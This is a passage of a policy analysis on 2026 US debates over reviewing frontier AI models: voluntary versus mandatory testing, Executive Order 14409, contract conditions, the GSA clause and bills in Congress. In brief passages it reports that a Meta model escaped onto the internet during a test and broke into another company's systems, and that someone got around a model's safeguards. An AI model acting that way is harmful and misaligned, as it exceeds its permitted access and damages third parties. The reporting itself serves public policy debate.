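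Trump did not do what his allies asked. Axios reported that even the officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring government approval. According to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*, Trump called off the May 21 signing of an order that contained only voluntary controls. The order he signed on June 2 was also voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation still welcomed it as one of the government's strongest actions so far on the security risks of frontier models.

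### What the polls asked

Supporters of mandatory review can point to large majorities in every poll on the subject. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) has the most detailed figures, from a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults some related questions on June 18 and 19 for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which has a margin of error of 2.8 points.

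| Poll | Question | In favour | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?" | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| AI Policy Institute | "Do you support or oppose formal safety review for advanced AI models?" | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| AI Policy Institute | "Which approach to reviewing advanced AI models would you prefer?" | 65% (required) | 22% (voluntary) | 14% |
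| AI Policy Institute | "Do you support or oppose this bill?" (a law requiring safety tests before release) | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Verasight | Support or oppose requiring review by "independent, third-party evaluators before deployment" | 89% | 12% | Not offered |
| Verasight | Support or oppose federal "authority to block the release" of a system found to pose a risk | 81% | 19% | Not offered |

The choice between required and voluntary review matters most for ARI's argument because Trump had just made that choice. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 70% of Democrats, 62% of Republicans and 62% of independents preferred required review. Support was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 50%.

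The size of the majority depends a good deal on the question. Support for federal oversight in the institute's survey ranged from 59% to 78%, and the highest figure came when respondents chose between mandatory guardrails and no regulation. The institute also recruited respondents through opt-in web panels, which are less reliable than random samples. One question was out of date, because the institute told respondents that White House officials were "considering" an order on a more formal review eight days after Trump had signed an order for a voluntary review.

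Verasight's numbers are higher partly because those questions had no "not sure" option. When Verasight did offer one, in a question about who should generally have the final say in safety disputes, 49% chose the government, 15% chose AI companies and 35% were unsure. The 49% is far below the 81%, although the questions differ.

Two other polls used broader questions. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports interviews with 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a voter file, between May 15 and 18. Of these, 77% called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, and 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority of the 1,202 adults Quinnipiac University surveyed from September 24 to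 27 favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety benchmarks, even if this slowed development. But 69% also agreed that staying ahead of China is important, and it is unclear which goal they would put first.

None of these results shows that the public supports withholding contracts. None of the AI Policy Institute's 35 questions or Verasight's 17 was about the government refusing to buy from a developer. Harbath did ask about federal AI contracts in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, and more respondents disapproved than approved of every government use tested. But those questions were about using AI in areas such as immigration and law enforcement, so the answers do not show whether voters would want a safety condition on the contracts or would rather have no contracts at all.

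Support for mandatory review doesn't show whether people would support making a review a condition of government contracts. People who want dangerous releases blocked might reject the condition as too weak, while some opponents of licensing might accept it as a milder alternative. A useful poll would ask whether the government should stop buying from a developer that skipped or failed a review, even if agencies lost a product they relied on.

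### ARI's argument in September 2026

On September 12 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on developers to improve their most advanced models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees', and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*. Americans for Responsible Innovation responded that day, applauding the progress while urging the federal government to "turn voluntary action into enforceable safeguards", according to the summary in its *Statements*.

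Carson had made the same argument in May about the CAISI agreements. The new promises weakened one part of it, because a major rival had copied Anthropic's commitment almost at once. But a company could still drop its commitment when it became inconvenient. OpenAI itself wrote that month that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and called for mandatory national rules. It wanted Congress to write them, so its statement supports required testing but not the denial of contracts.

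"Enforceable safeguards" could mean contract terms, a statute or both, but by then Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had turned its attention towards Congress. It had published its plan for legislation in August, when Carson compared AI developers with carmakers, banks and drug companies in an ARI statement. Those industries get their basic safety rules from laws and regulators, not from government purchasing terms. On September 16 ARI publicised an appeal to the Senate in which more than two dozen organisations and AI safety leaders opposed any federal AI framework without clear safety standards.

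ARI was also still trying to improve the voluntary system. On September 9, it joined the Center for Democracy and Technology and other groups in asking the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models, warning that a lack of accountability would probably erode public trust (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Without seeing the framework, outsiders could hardly judge whether voluntary review was working.

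Some of the experts and former government evaluators who spoke to the Associated Press thought the companies were trying to set the terms of their own oversight. In Verasight's June survey, 43% of respondents had already said that AI companies designed their regulatory proposals mainly to benefit themselves, while only 9% said mainly to protect the public.

On September 29 Trump announced an agreement under which the companies would police themselves. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". More developers had accepted outside scrutiny than when Carson wrote his letter, but the government still had not made their contracts depend on it.

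## The case for keeping review voluntary

In May 2026 some Trump administration officials wanted much the same thing as Carson, an order requiring developers to submit their models for review as a condition of government contracts. They had lost the argument by May 20, when Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the latest draft contained only a plan for voluntary vetting. The case for keeping review voluntary comes mainly from free-market policy groups and people close to the AI industry, but also from a researcher who worries about what frontier models can do.

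### From drug approval to a voluntary order

The White House talked to companies about its plans before the press learned of them. Officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the week before May 4, according to Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). One proposal was a government review process for new models. A working group of technology executives and officials would design the oversight, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

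On May 6 Kevin Hassett described a possible order under which models that might create vulnerabilities would reach the public only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The comparison implied a power to block releases, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a new drug off the American market until its maker has shown that it works and is acceptably safe.

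Other officials disagreed. On May 7, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* that the White House had worked on several draft orders. By then the administration was already distancing itself from tighter regulation, according to Uren (2026) in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*. Part of the disagreement was over who would do the testing. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a new evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, although CAISI was already doing this work at the Commerce Department. On May 8, CAISI took down the web page announcing its three new agreements, three days after posting it.

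The press reported two different ideas about federal contracts. Mitchell's sources described one resembling ARI's, in which a developer would have to submit its models to be eligible for government work. Nextgov/FCW (2026) reported on draft contract language about who decides how the government may use a model it has bought. One source said the language was meant to make clear that this is up to the "democratically elected government" and "not solely a company". That looks like a response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over its contract terms. The language would have limited the restrictions a developer can place on its government customers, and did not address whether a model was safe to release. Nextgov/FCW could not establish whether it was meant for the planned order or a separate initiative. Neither idea is in the order that Trump signed.

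The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on the afternoon of May 21. It called the event off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers down and let China take the lead. Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also reportedly spoke to Trump before the postponement (The Washington Times, 2026). Trump presented the decision as his own and told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker".

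Frazier and Rozenshtein, who had a leaked copy of the draft order, found that it contained the same clause disclaiming any licensing requirement as the final order. The main known change over the next twelve days was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30.

### How section 3 works

The review is in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). There, Trump gave three agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. The agencies were the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. Most of the rest of the order is about strengthening the government's own cyber defences.

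A model is a "covered frontier model" if it passes a threshold that officials set on a benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the White House science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its model scored. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers might not know in advance whether a model would qualify. It also thought foreign developers might get into trouble at home for handing their models to an American intelligence agency.

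Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a few selected organisations on October 1 and launch it publicly later. During development, the developer can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access from about September 1, on terms that protect the developer's trade secrets. The developer and the government can also work together to choose the selected organisations, called "trusted partners". These might be banks or power companies, which would use their early access to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

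The 30 days therefore end when trusted partners get the model. News reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release, but if the partners have the model to themselves for several weeks, officials have more than 30 days to act on their findings before the public release.

Section 3 has no provision for a model that turns out to be dangerous. Mitchell's sources had predicted in May that the order would postpone the question of what to do about such a model. Officials can warn the developer or try to persuade it to wait, but section 3 gives them no power to refuse a release. Trump also ruled out reading the section as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

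This disclaimer covers only section 3. The order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact and gives developers no right to enforce its terms in court. Developers could decline the review under the order, but the government still had ways to take a model off the market. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that on June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 system to vetted partners at first. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials worked with Anthropic on security before its models became available again.

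### The order and the letter compared

| Point | Americans for Responsible Innovation's letter | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers above a spending or revenue threshold | Models above a classified threshold of cyber capability |
| Dangers | Cyber and CBRNE at a minimum, with others to consider | Cyber only |
| Lead body | CAISI at least advises; no named decision-maker | NSA director decides which models are covered |
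| Time limit | None | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Result of the review | A greenlight, or none | No decision on release |
| Cost of declining | Loss of federal contracts | None |
| Early access for defenders | Not mentioned | Trusted partners |
| Reporting by developers | Cyber and CBRNE reports under the Defense Production Act, plus incident reporting | None |
| Openness | Public catalogue of methods and findings, with exceptions | Classified benchmark, no duty to publish the framework |
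| Permanence | Congress should make it law | A later president can revoke it |

Trump's order names an official and sets a time limit, both of which Carson left open. But the NSA director decides only whether a model is covered, while ARI's plan would require someone to decide whether the developer should release it. CAISI has a much smaller role than Carson wanted. The order mentions its parent agency, NIST, only as one of the bodies the agencies must consult.

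The two plans also have different purposes. Carson wanted to give developers a strong reason not to release a dangerous model. The order is meant to give defenders a head start, much as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, on the assumption that the model is coming anyway. The head start is useful even without agreement on when a model is too dangerous to release, but it does little for organisations that are not trusted partners and cannot fix their systems in time.

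According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order might leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. Only the first gap would arise because the scheme is voluntary. The service also pointed out that the order provides no new money, and that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems would create a target for attackers. A mandatory review would have both problems too, probably on a larger scale.

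### The framework of August 2026

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials annoyed ARI and others by not publishing the framework, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from people briefed on a staff-level meeting at the White House on August 4.

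Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers a model if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. A closed-source model is one whose developer does not release the weights, but "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks" have no clear definition. A month later, a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting summed up the government's message to developers about which models were covered: "you know what I mean".

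The framework's exception for open models is a large one, since developers cannot recall them after release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August 4 meeting they were considering adding open models. Even if they were added, the framework would depend on developers wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", as a source put it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chinese developers have little reason to care about that or about ARI's contract condition.

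During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have only limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean that a company's own staff would have to use the model less while the government tested it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch. A mix of administration officials would run the review, with no single agency in charge. OpenAI had asked for Commerce's AI safety specialists to be at the centre of the testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026).

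In September Axios reported that companies still did not know how to start the process or who would have access to their models. The framework also had no procedure for reporting incidents publicly, although Carson had asked for an incident reporting system in May and several developers had since disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

### Meta and the other participants

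The government has not published a list of participants. Forlini names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those at the August 4 meeting, and Nolan adds Google. She reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. According to Kommersant's *Белый дом договорился с IT-гигантами о проверках ИИ-моделей*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, developers of advanced closed models would give the government access 30 days before official release.

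In June, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to share its models with the government for review, and officials were emailing the company to press it to agree, according to The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. Meta replied that it was working through the details and hoped to "sign the agreement soon". Six weeks later it attended the White House meeting where, by Nolan's account, the companies accepted the framework. There are no press reports of Meta signing a testing agreement with CAISI itself.

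Zuckerberg then signed the accord that Trump announced on September 29. The accord has four layers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers. Trump called the accord morally binding. At a meeting in early December, Meta and the five other signers agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027.

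Supporters of voluntary review can fairly point to Meta, the last major holdout, which agreed to take part without a law or contract condition requiring it. Its reasons are less clear, because it was deciding just after the government had forced Anthropic to take two models offline and may have expected something worse if it refused.

### Punishing harm afterwards

A Politico newsletter from the week of Hassett's remark, reposted by the AI advocacy group Encode, included several of the main objections to mandatory review. The critics were arguing against requiring government approval before a model's release. Under ARI's plan, a developer that gave up its federal contracts could still release its model, so some of their points apply less strongly to that plan.

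Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that American technology policy has mostly been "ex-post and responsive". A company can launch a product without permission, and the law punishes the company if the product does harm. This approach spares officials from guessing which products will be dangerous and lets harmless ones reach the public without delay. Thierer also thought requiring approval might raise a free-speech problem.

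Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) that lawsuits would gradually show which AI capabilities and design choices injure people, and that companies would develop standards from the results. He conceded that this would be slower and messier than licensing, but thought it would adapt better as the technology changed.

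The newsletter replied that if models like Mythos are as powerful as their makers claim, waiting for harm could mean a catastrophe that is hard to mitigate. Liability works best when victims can trace an injury to a company that can pay for it. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals across a country, a court might struggle to decide how much of the blame was the developer's, and no verdict would undo the deaths. Frazier and Rozenshtein also expect a government without an orderly process to react to a serious attack with hurried, indiscriminate rules, so people who oppose careful vetting now may get something they like much less. These replies are convincing for rare disasters but much weaker for everyday harms such as bad advice or defamation, where courts can learn from case to case. However, ARI did not propose to review models for those everyday harms.

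### False security and long queues

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, thought government approval would create "a false sense of security". People use a general-purpose model in far more settings than any laboratory can imitate. Lyons made a similar point about Hassett's comparison with drugs. A drug has fixed chemical properties and bounded risks, whereas a model can behave differently with each of a nearly infinite range of inputs. Lyons doubted that the government could certify a model as safe if its own developers cannot predict when it will make things up.

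Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, shared the worry that people might relax after an approval. He proposed continuing to monitor and change the model after release, which a review beforehand does not prevent. Carson had also wanted incident reporting to continue after launch. Chilson himself supported CAISI's voluntary testing because the government may know things about foreign adversaries and its own systems that companies do not. He therefore accepts that developers may learn something useful from the tests, and he objects mostly to what people would read into an official approval. Voluntary review can mislead people in the same way. According to Nolan, smaller developers and those that publish their models already fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

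Chilson's other concern was that models would queue for review. He noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, if every model spent 90 days in review, testers would be working on about six at any time. A 30-day review would cut that to two but give testers a third of the time with each model. Frazier and Rozenshtein were unsure whether CAISI had the resources even for voluntary reviews.

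Delays are worse for developers when review is mandatory. Under the order, a developer can stop waiting and release its model, but under ARI's plan it would lose its contracts by doing so, and Carson set no deadline for the government to finish. Supporters of mandatory review would have to add both a deadline and enough staff to meet it. But delay also gives them an argument. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that a developer that takes part in a voluntary review ships later than a rival that does not. Requiring review for every large developer would mean that the more careful companies were not the only ones delayed.

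### Models used inside companies

Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objected that a review at release comes at the wrong point. She told the newsletter that many of the most worrying risks come from how developers use their models internally. Barriers to release would not help with those risks, she argued, and would lengthen the time a company has an advanced model that the public and independent experts cannot examine.

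Events over the summer supported her. In August Meta disclosed that, after a mistake by an outside testing company, its Muse Spark 1.1 model had got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and broken into another company's systems. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) told Meta that this and similar incidents at its competitors showed the potential risks of using pre-release models internally.

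One answer to Toner is to review models before a developer starts using them widely inside the company. ARI's August plan for legislation already covers internal use. Her objection therefore applies more to the timing in the May letter than to compulsory review itself. The voluntary framework has the same weakness, because officials asked for models that were nearly ready to launch. Limiting employees' access during the review might help a little, but only for the last few weeks, after what may be months of internal use.

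Toner preferred to give the government early access and an advisory role, without a veto. She thought it would obviously have been better if CISA had had early access to Mythos and had been helping to coordinate the defence of critical infrastructure. The order comes close to this, but because the government can only advise, a developer can listen to a warning and release the model anyway.

### Competition

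Lyons also worried about smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford to get a model approved much more easily than a startup can, so licensing tends to protect the market leaders. He noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for federal licensing in 2023. Lyons did not doubt that Altman was sincere about the risks, but economists have long known that established companies sometimes welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. He thought a license would also push developers towards similar products, leaving them fewer ways to compete.

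Carson's spending and revenue thresholds are a fairly good reply to the point about startups, most of which would fall below them. But a company approaching those limits would still face new costs and delays just as it was starting to challenge the leaders. The voluntary framework also affects competition. Only a handful of companies attended when officials presented it, and Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that the government could pick winners and losers by helping to choose the trusted partners.

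Lyons also argued that nobody had to force Anthropic to hold Mythos back, since companies have reputational and commercial reasons to police themselves. That was true of Anthropic in April, but ARI was worried about its rivals, which may have fewer customers to lose or be more desperate to catch up.

Trump cited competition with China when he cancelled the May signing. A mandatory review would delay American developers but not their Chinese rivals, and 30 or 90 days could matter when the gap is small. But unclear rules also do harm. In a letter before the August 4 meeting, five Democratic senators argued that sudden restrictions on American models would drive customers to Chinese ones. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Toner's centre, told Gioino that price and the freedom to adapt a downloaded model were bigger reasons for switching, although he agreed that the administration's unpredictability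 made things worse. Clear mandatory rules might therefore do less damage than a voluntary system in which the government sometimes intervenes without warning. A voluntary system with clear limits could give customers the same certainty, but after the June directive against Anthropic they would have reason to doubt that officials would respect those limits.

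## The case for a law instead of contract terms

A law passed by Congress could bind officials as well as developers. It could state which models need testing, who decides whether to release them, how long the decision may take and how a developer can challenge it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted something like this. In an August letter quoted by Fortune, she wrote that companies needed "clear rules, not constantly changing dictates".

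Americans for Responsible Innovation also asked for a law in its May letter, so the disagreement is about what to do until Congress passes one. Carson thought contracts could enforce a review until then. Others think contract terms are a poor way to make rules for AI, and point out that officials can use them to weaken safeguards as well as require them.

### Rules made in private

In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) objected that the rules for military AI increasingly come from private agreements with individual companies, which she calls "regulation by contract". Tillipman, who heads procurement law studies at George Washington University's law school, wrote in March, soon after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic and made a deal with OpenAI. Congress debates a bill in public and the resulting law applies to everyone it covers, whereas a contract binds only its signatories,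 who can change it whenever they agree.

Tillipman's main example is OpenAI's deal, which the company negotiated in a few days. After a public backlash, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted amended terms on social media. Congress had no part in choosing the wording, which barred intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman thought the word "intentionally" might leave out information about Americans that the system collects as a by-product of another task. OpenAI had not published the full agreement or said what type of contract it was, so outsiders could not tell how much of it the company could enforce.

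Contracts also do little to help a company that disagrees with how the government applies them. Under the usual rules, the company has to keep working and file a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, which may bring it some money months or years later. Some of the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside that act, so the company has only the remedies it negotiated. It might have a right to end the agreement, but by then the agency has already used the system in the way the company objected to.

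Tillipman was writing about military uses of AI, two months before Carson's letter. Carson's condition would be more open than the deals Tillipman criticised, since all developers would face the same rule, CAISI would publish its methods, and Carson suggested a public catalogue of findings. Tillipman's point about slow remedies still applies. If an agency cancelled a contract because a developer had no greenlight, and a court later found the refusal unjustified, the developer might recover some money, but its competitors would have had months to win over its customers. A president could add a deadline and a fast appeal to the contract rules, but a later president could remove them without a vote in Congress.

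The voluntary framework of August 2026 is a more recent example of unpublished rules. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations asked for it to be made public. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for national security, but they wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure, partly so that Congress could draw on them in writing a law. They also feared that a framework shown only to the largest companies would help those companies shape the rules in their own favour. The signers included Public Citizen, on the left, and two free-market groups, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. Adam Thierer of R Street had argued against requiring approval. A law could also authorise a classified benchmark, but members of Congress would have to vote for that secrecy.

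### The General Services Administration's AI clause

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) circulated a draft contract clause for AI systems. In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, Tillipman (2026) supported the parts that would stop vendors from using government data to train models for other customers, make it easier for agencies to change vendors, and let the government test what it bought. She thought agencies had lacked these protections for too long.

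Tillipman was much more critical of a rule about refusals. Under the draft, an AI system must not refuse a government request because of the vendor's own "discretionary policies". The vendor would not have to retrain its model, so the rule seems to apply to the filters and instructions that companies put around it. Tillipman pointed out many of these exist because the model is unreliable. Suppose a vendor blocks questions about drug doses because it knows the model often gets them wrong. Removing the block would satisfy the rule, but the wrong answers might then violate another part of the same clause, which requires truthful output. The draft did not settle who would bear the loss if an agency relied on a bad answer.

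The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to the same rule. In EFF's *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026), Corynne McSherry accepted using government purchasing to pursue policy goals, and thought officials should withhold money from contractors with inadequate security. But she considered it misguided to limit safeguards a company believes are necessary. Vendors would also have to license their systems for "all lawful purposes", which worried her because the government has a record of interpreting surveillance law loosely. EFF and three other groups filed joint comments, and McSherry wanted the GSA to start over.

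This clause and Carson's condition could put conflicting demands on the same developer. CAISI might clear a model because its safeguards block help with biological weapons, and a federal customer could then ask for the model without those safeguards. The developer could argue that a safeguard it needs for clearance is not "discretionary", but writing that exception into the clause would be safer.

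The draft also let the government run automated tests without revealing its data or methods. Tillipman understood the secrecy, since vendors may tune a product to a test they have seen. She proposed telling vendors the criteria and giving them a chance to fix any problems. A review before release could work the same way, and developers would know what they had to do to win approval.

The GSA revised the clause and published it as a proposed rule on June 17. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency had received more than 75 comments by the August deadline and that large technology companies were still unhappy. Much of the argument was about who would have to comply. Palantir, which sells software that can run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold companies like itself responsible for models they do not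 control. Nvidia feared that agencies would lose access to downloadable models because the duties would fall on the models' publishers, which could not comply. Those publishers may have no dealings with the government and never see its data. Palantir asked the GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no independent authority to make one for the whole government.

The history of this clause weakens Tillipman's argument about secrecy. The GSA published the text, took comments, held a listening session and revised its draft, a far more open process than the negotiations over OpenAI's contract. But the process was slow, and five months after the first draft the GSA was still considering the rule. A clause requiring clearance before a public release would probably be at least as controversial.

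### NSPM-11

Trump moved faster on national security contracts. On June 5, three days after he signed the voluntary order, he issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with security work. He told them to make sure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system their missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval.

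He also told them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This applies even if a company works only as a subcontractor. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to one year when national security requires it, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the order to mean ending contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

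The wording could cover more than that, because the memorandum's policies also call for reliable systems and rigorous testing, and forbid unlawful surveillance. An agency could in principle drop a vendor whose models kept failing. But EPIC, a privacy group that had joined EFF's comments on the GSA clause, thought the memorandum gave only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy law (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

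Like Carson's condition, NSPM-11 would make a company's conduct a reason to deny it government work. But the memorandum pressures vendors to give up control over their models, and it tells agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay". A clearance requirement would sometimes have delayed this. Trump also wrote that the memorandum gives nobody any rights to enforce in court. The waiver is still a useful idea, because Carson made no exception for products the government badly needs, and a waiver with a time limit would provide one.

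Contract terms can also affect what Congress can find out. On November 20 Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work or communications with the executive branch. Crowell & Moring reported that contractors must follow instructions to withhold any communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. Carson wanted the government to report to Congress regularly, as a check on the reviewers. The November order would make it harder for Congress to compare those reports with what developers say about their own reviews.

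### Plans from outside Congress

By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had a detailed plan for a law, with no contract condition. Each covered developer would publish a safety framework, and a federal regulator would set minimum standards for those frameworks. Government examiners would test the models, check that developers followed their frameworks, and decide whether the frameworks met the standards. A permanent team would supervise each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Developers would also report every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research.

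ARI no longer asked for approval before every release. A developer that broke the rules would face penalties under the statute, and in an emergency senior officials could halt work on a model or recall one already in use. To keep an emergency order in force, the government would have to show a court substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This plan adds several things the May letter lacked, including minimum standards and a way to challenge an emergency order. A regulator with these powers would have little need to threaten a developer's contracts.

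Third Way's *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) proposed a firmer rule, that a model that fails its review should stay off the market. Either CAISI or licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, would do the review. Sexton thought the government already had a veto in practice and used it unpredictably. Officials issued the June directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company found a way around the model's safeguards, not after a systematic test. They took no such action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considered similarly capable, and they later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining why.

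Sexton saw problems with using either CAISI or private auditors as the reviewer. CAISI is part of the executive branch, so the White House could interfere with its decisions. Private auditors would be further from politics, but the developers would pay them, which might make them reluctant to fail a model. He wanted Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year, whichever reviewer it chose.

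On the day Trump signed the voluntary order, OpenAI proposed compulsory testing in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

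Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the plan, argued that this "mandatory" review is closer to advice. The review would also be weakest when CAISI had the most work, because CAISI would then be most likely to miss its deadlines. Khan suggested giving CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the developer proceed automatically. OpenAI would keep developers liable for severe harm, but Khan noted that liability does not undo a catastrophe.

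OpenAI did include a rule about government purchasing. Agencies could not run a frontier system on their own computers unless it had been through a recognised safety evaluation, and they could not buy products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work. This is much narrower than Carson's condition because it covers only what the government itself uses and requires an evaluation but no greenlight. That makes it easier to defend as a customer's precaution, but it would also put less pressure on developers over their public releases. Khan thought the rule would be fairly easy to enforce because the government controls its own purchasing. But like Carson's condition, it depends on evaluation standards that do not exist yet, and it might leave agencies with a short list of established suppliers.

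Anthropic went further than OpenAI on releases. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, Dario Amodei called for a government power to "block or deter" the release of any model with a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, though he warned against making that power too broad. On November 30, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he added that developers should have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, the government could block it, and outside evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

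Amodei also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor. The wait would address Helen Toner's objection that a review at launch misses the risks of internal use. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thought slowing development was not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

The plans also differ on whether federal law should override state laws. OpenAI wanted Congress to override those that deal with the same risks. Khan warned that doing this before CAISI had working tests might leave a period with no effective rules. ARI would let states set stricter requirements than the federal ones. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that Amodei opposes broad federal preemption.

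### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals on frontier AI before Congress as of December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

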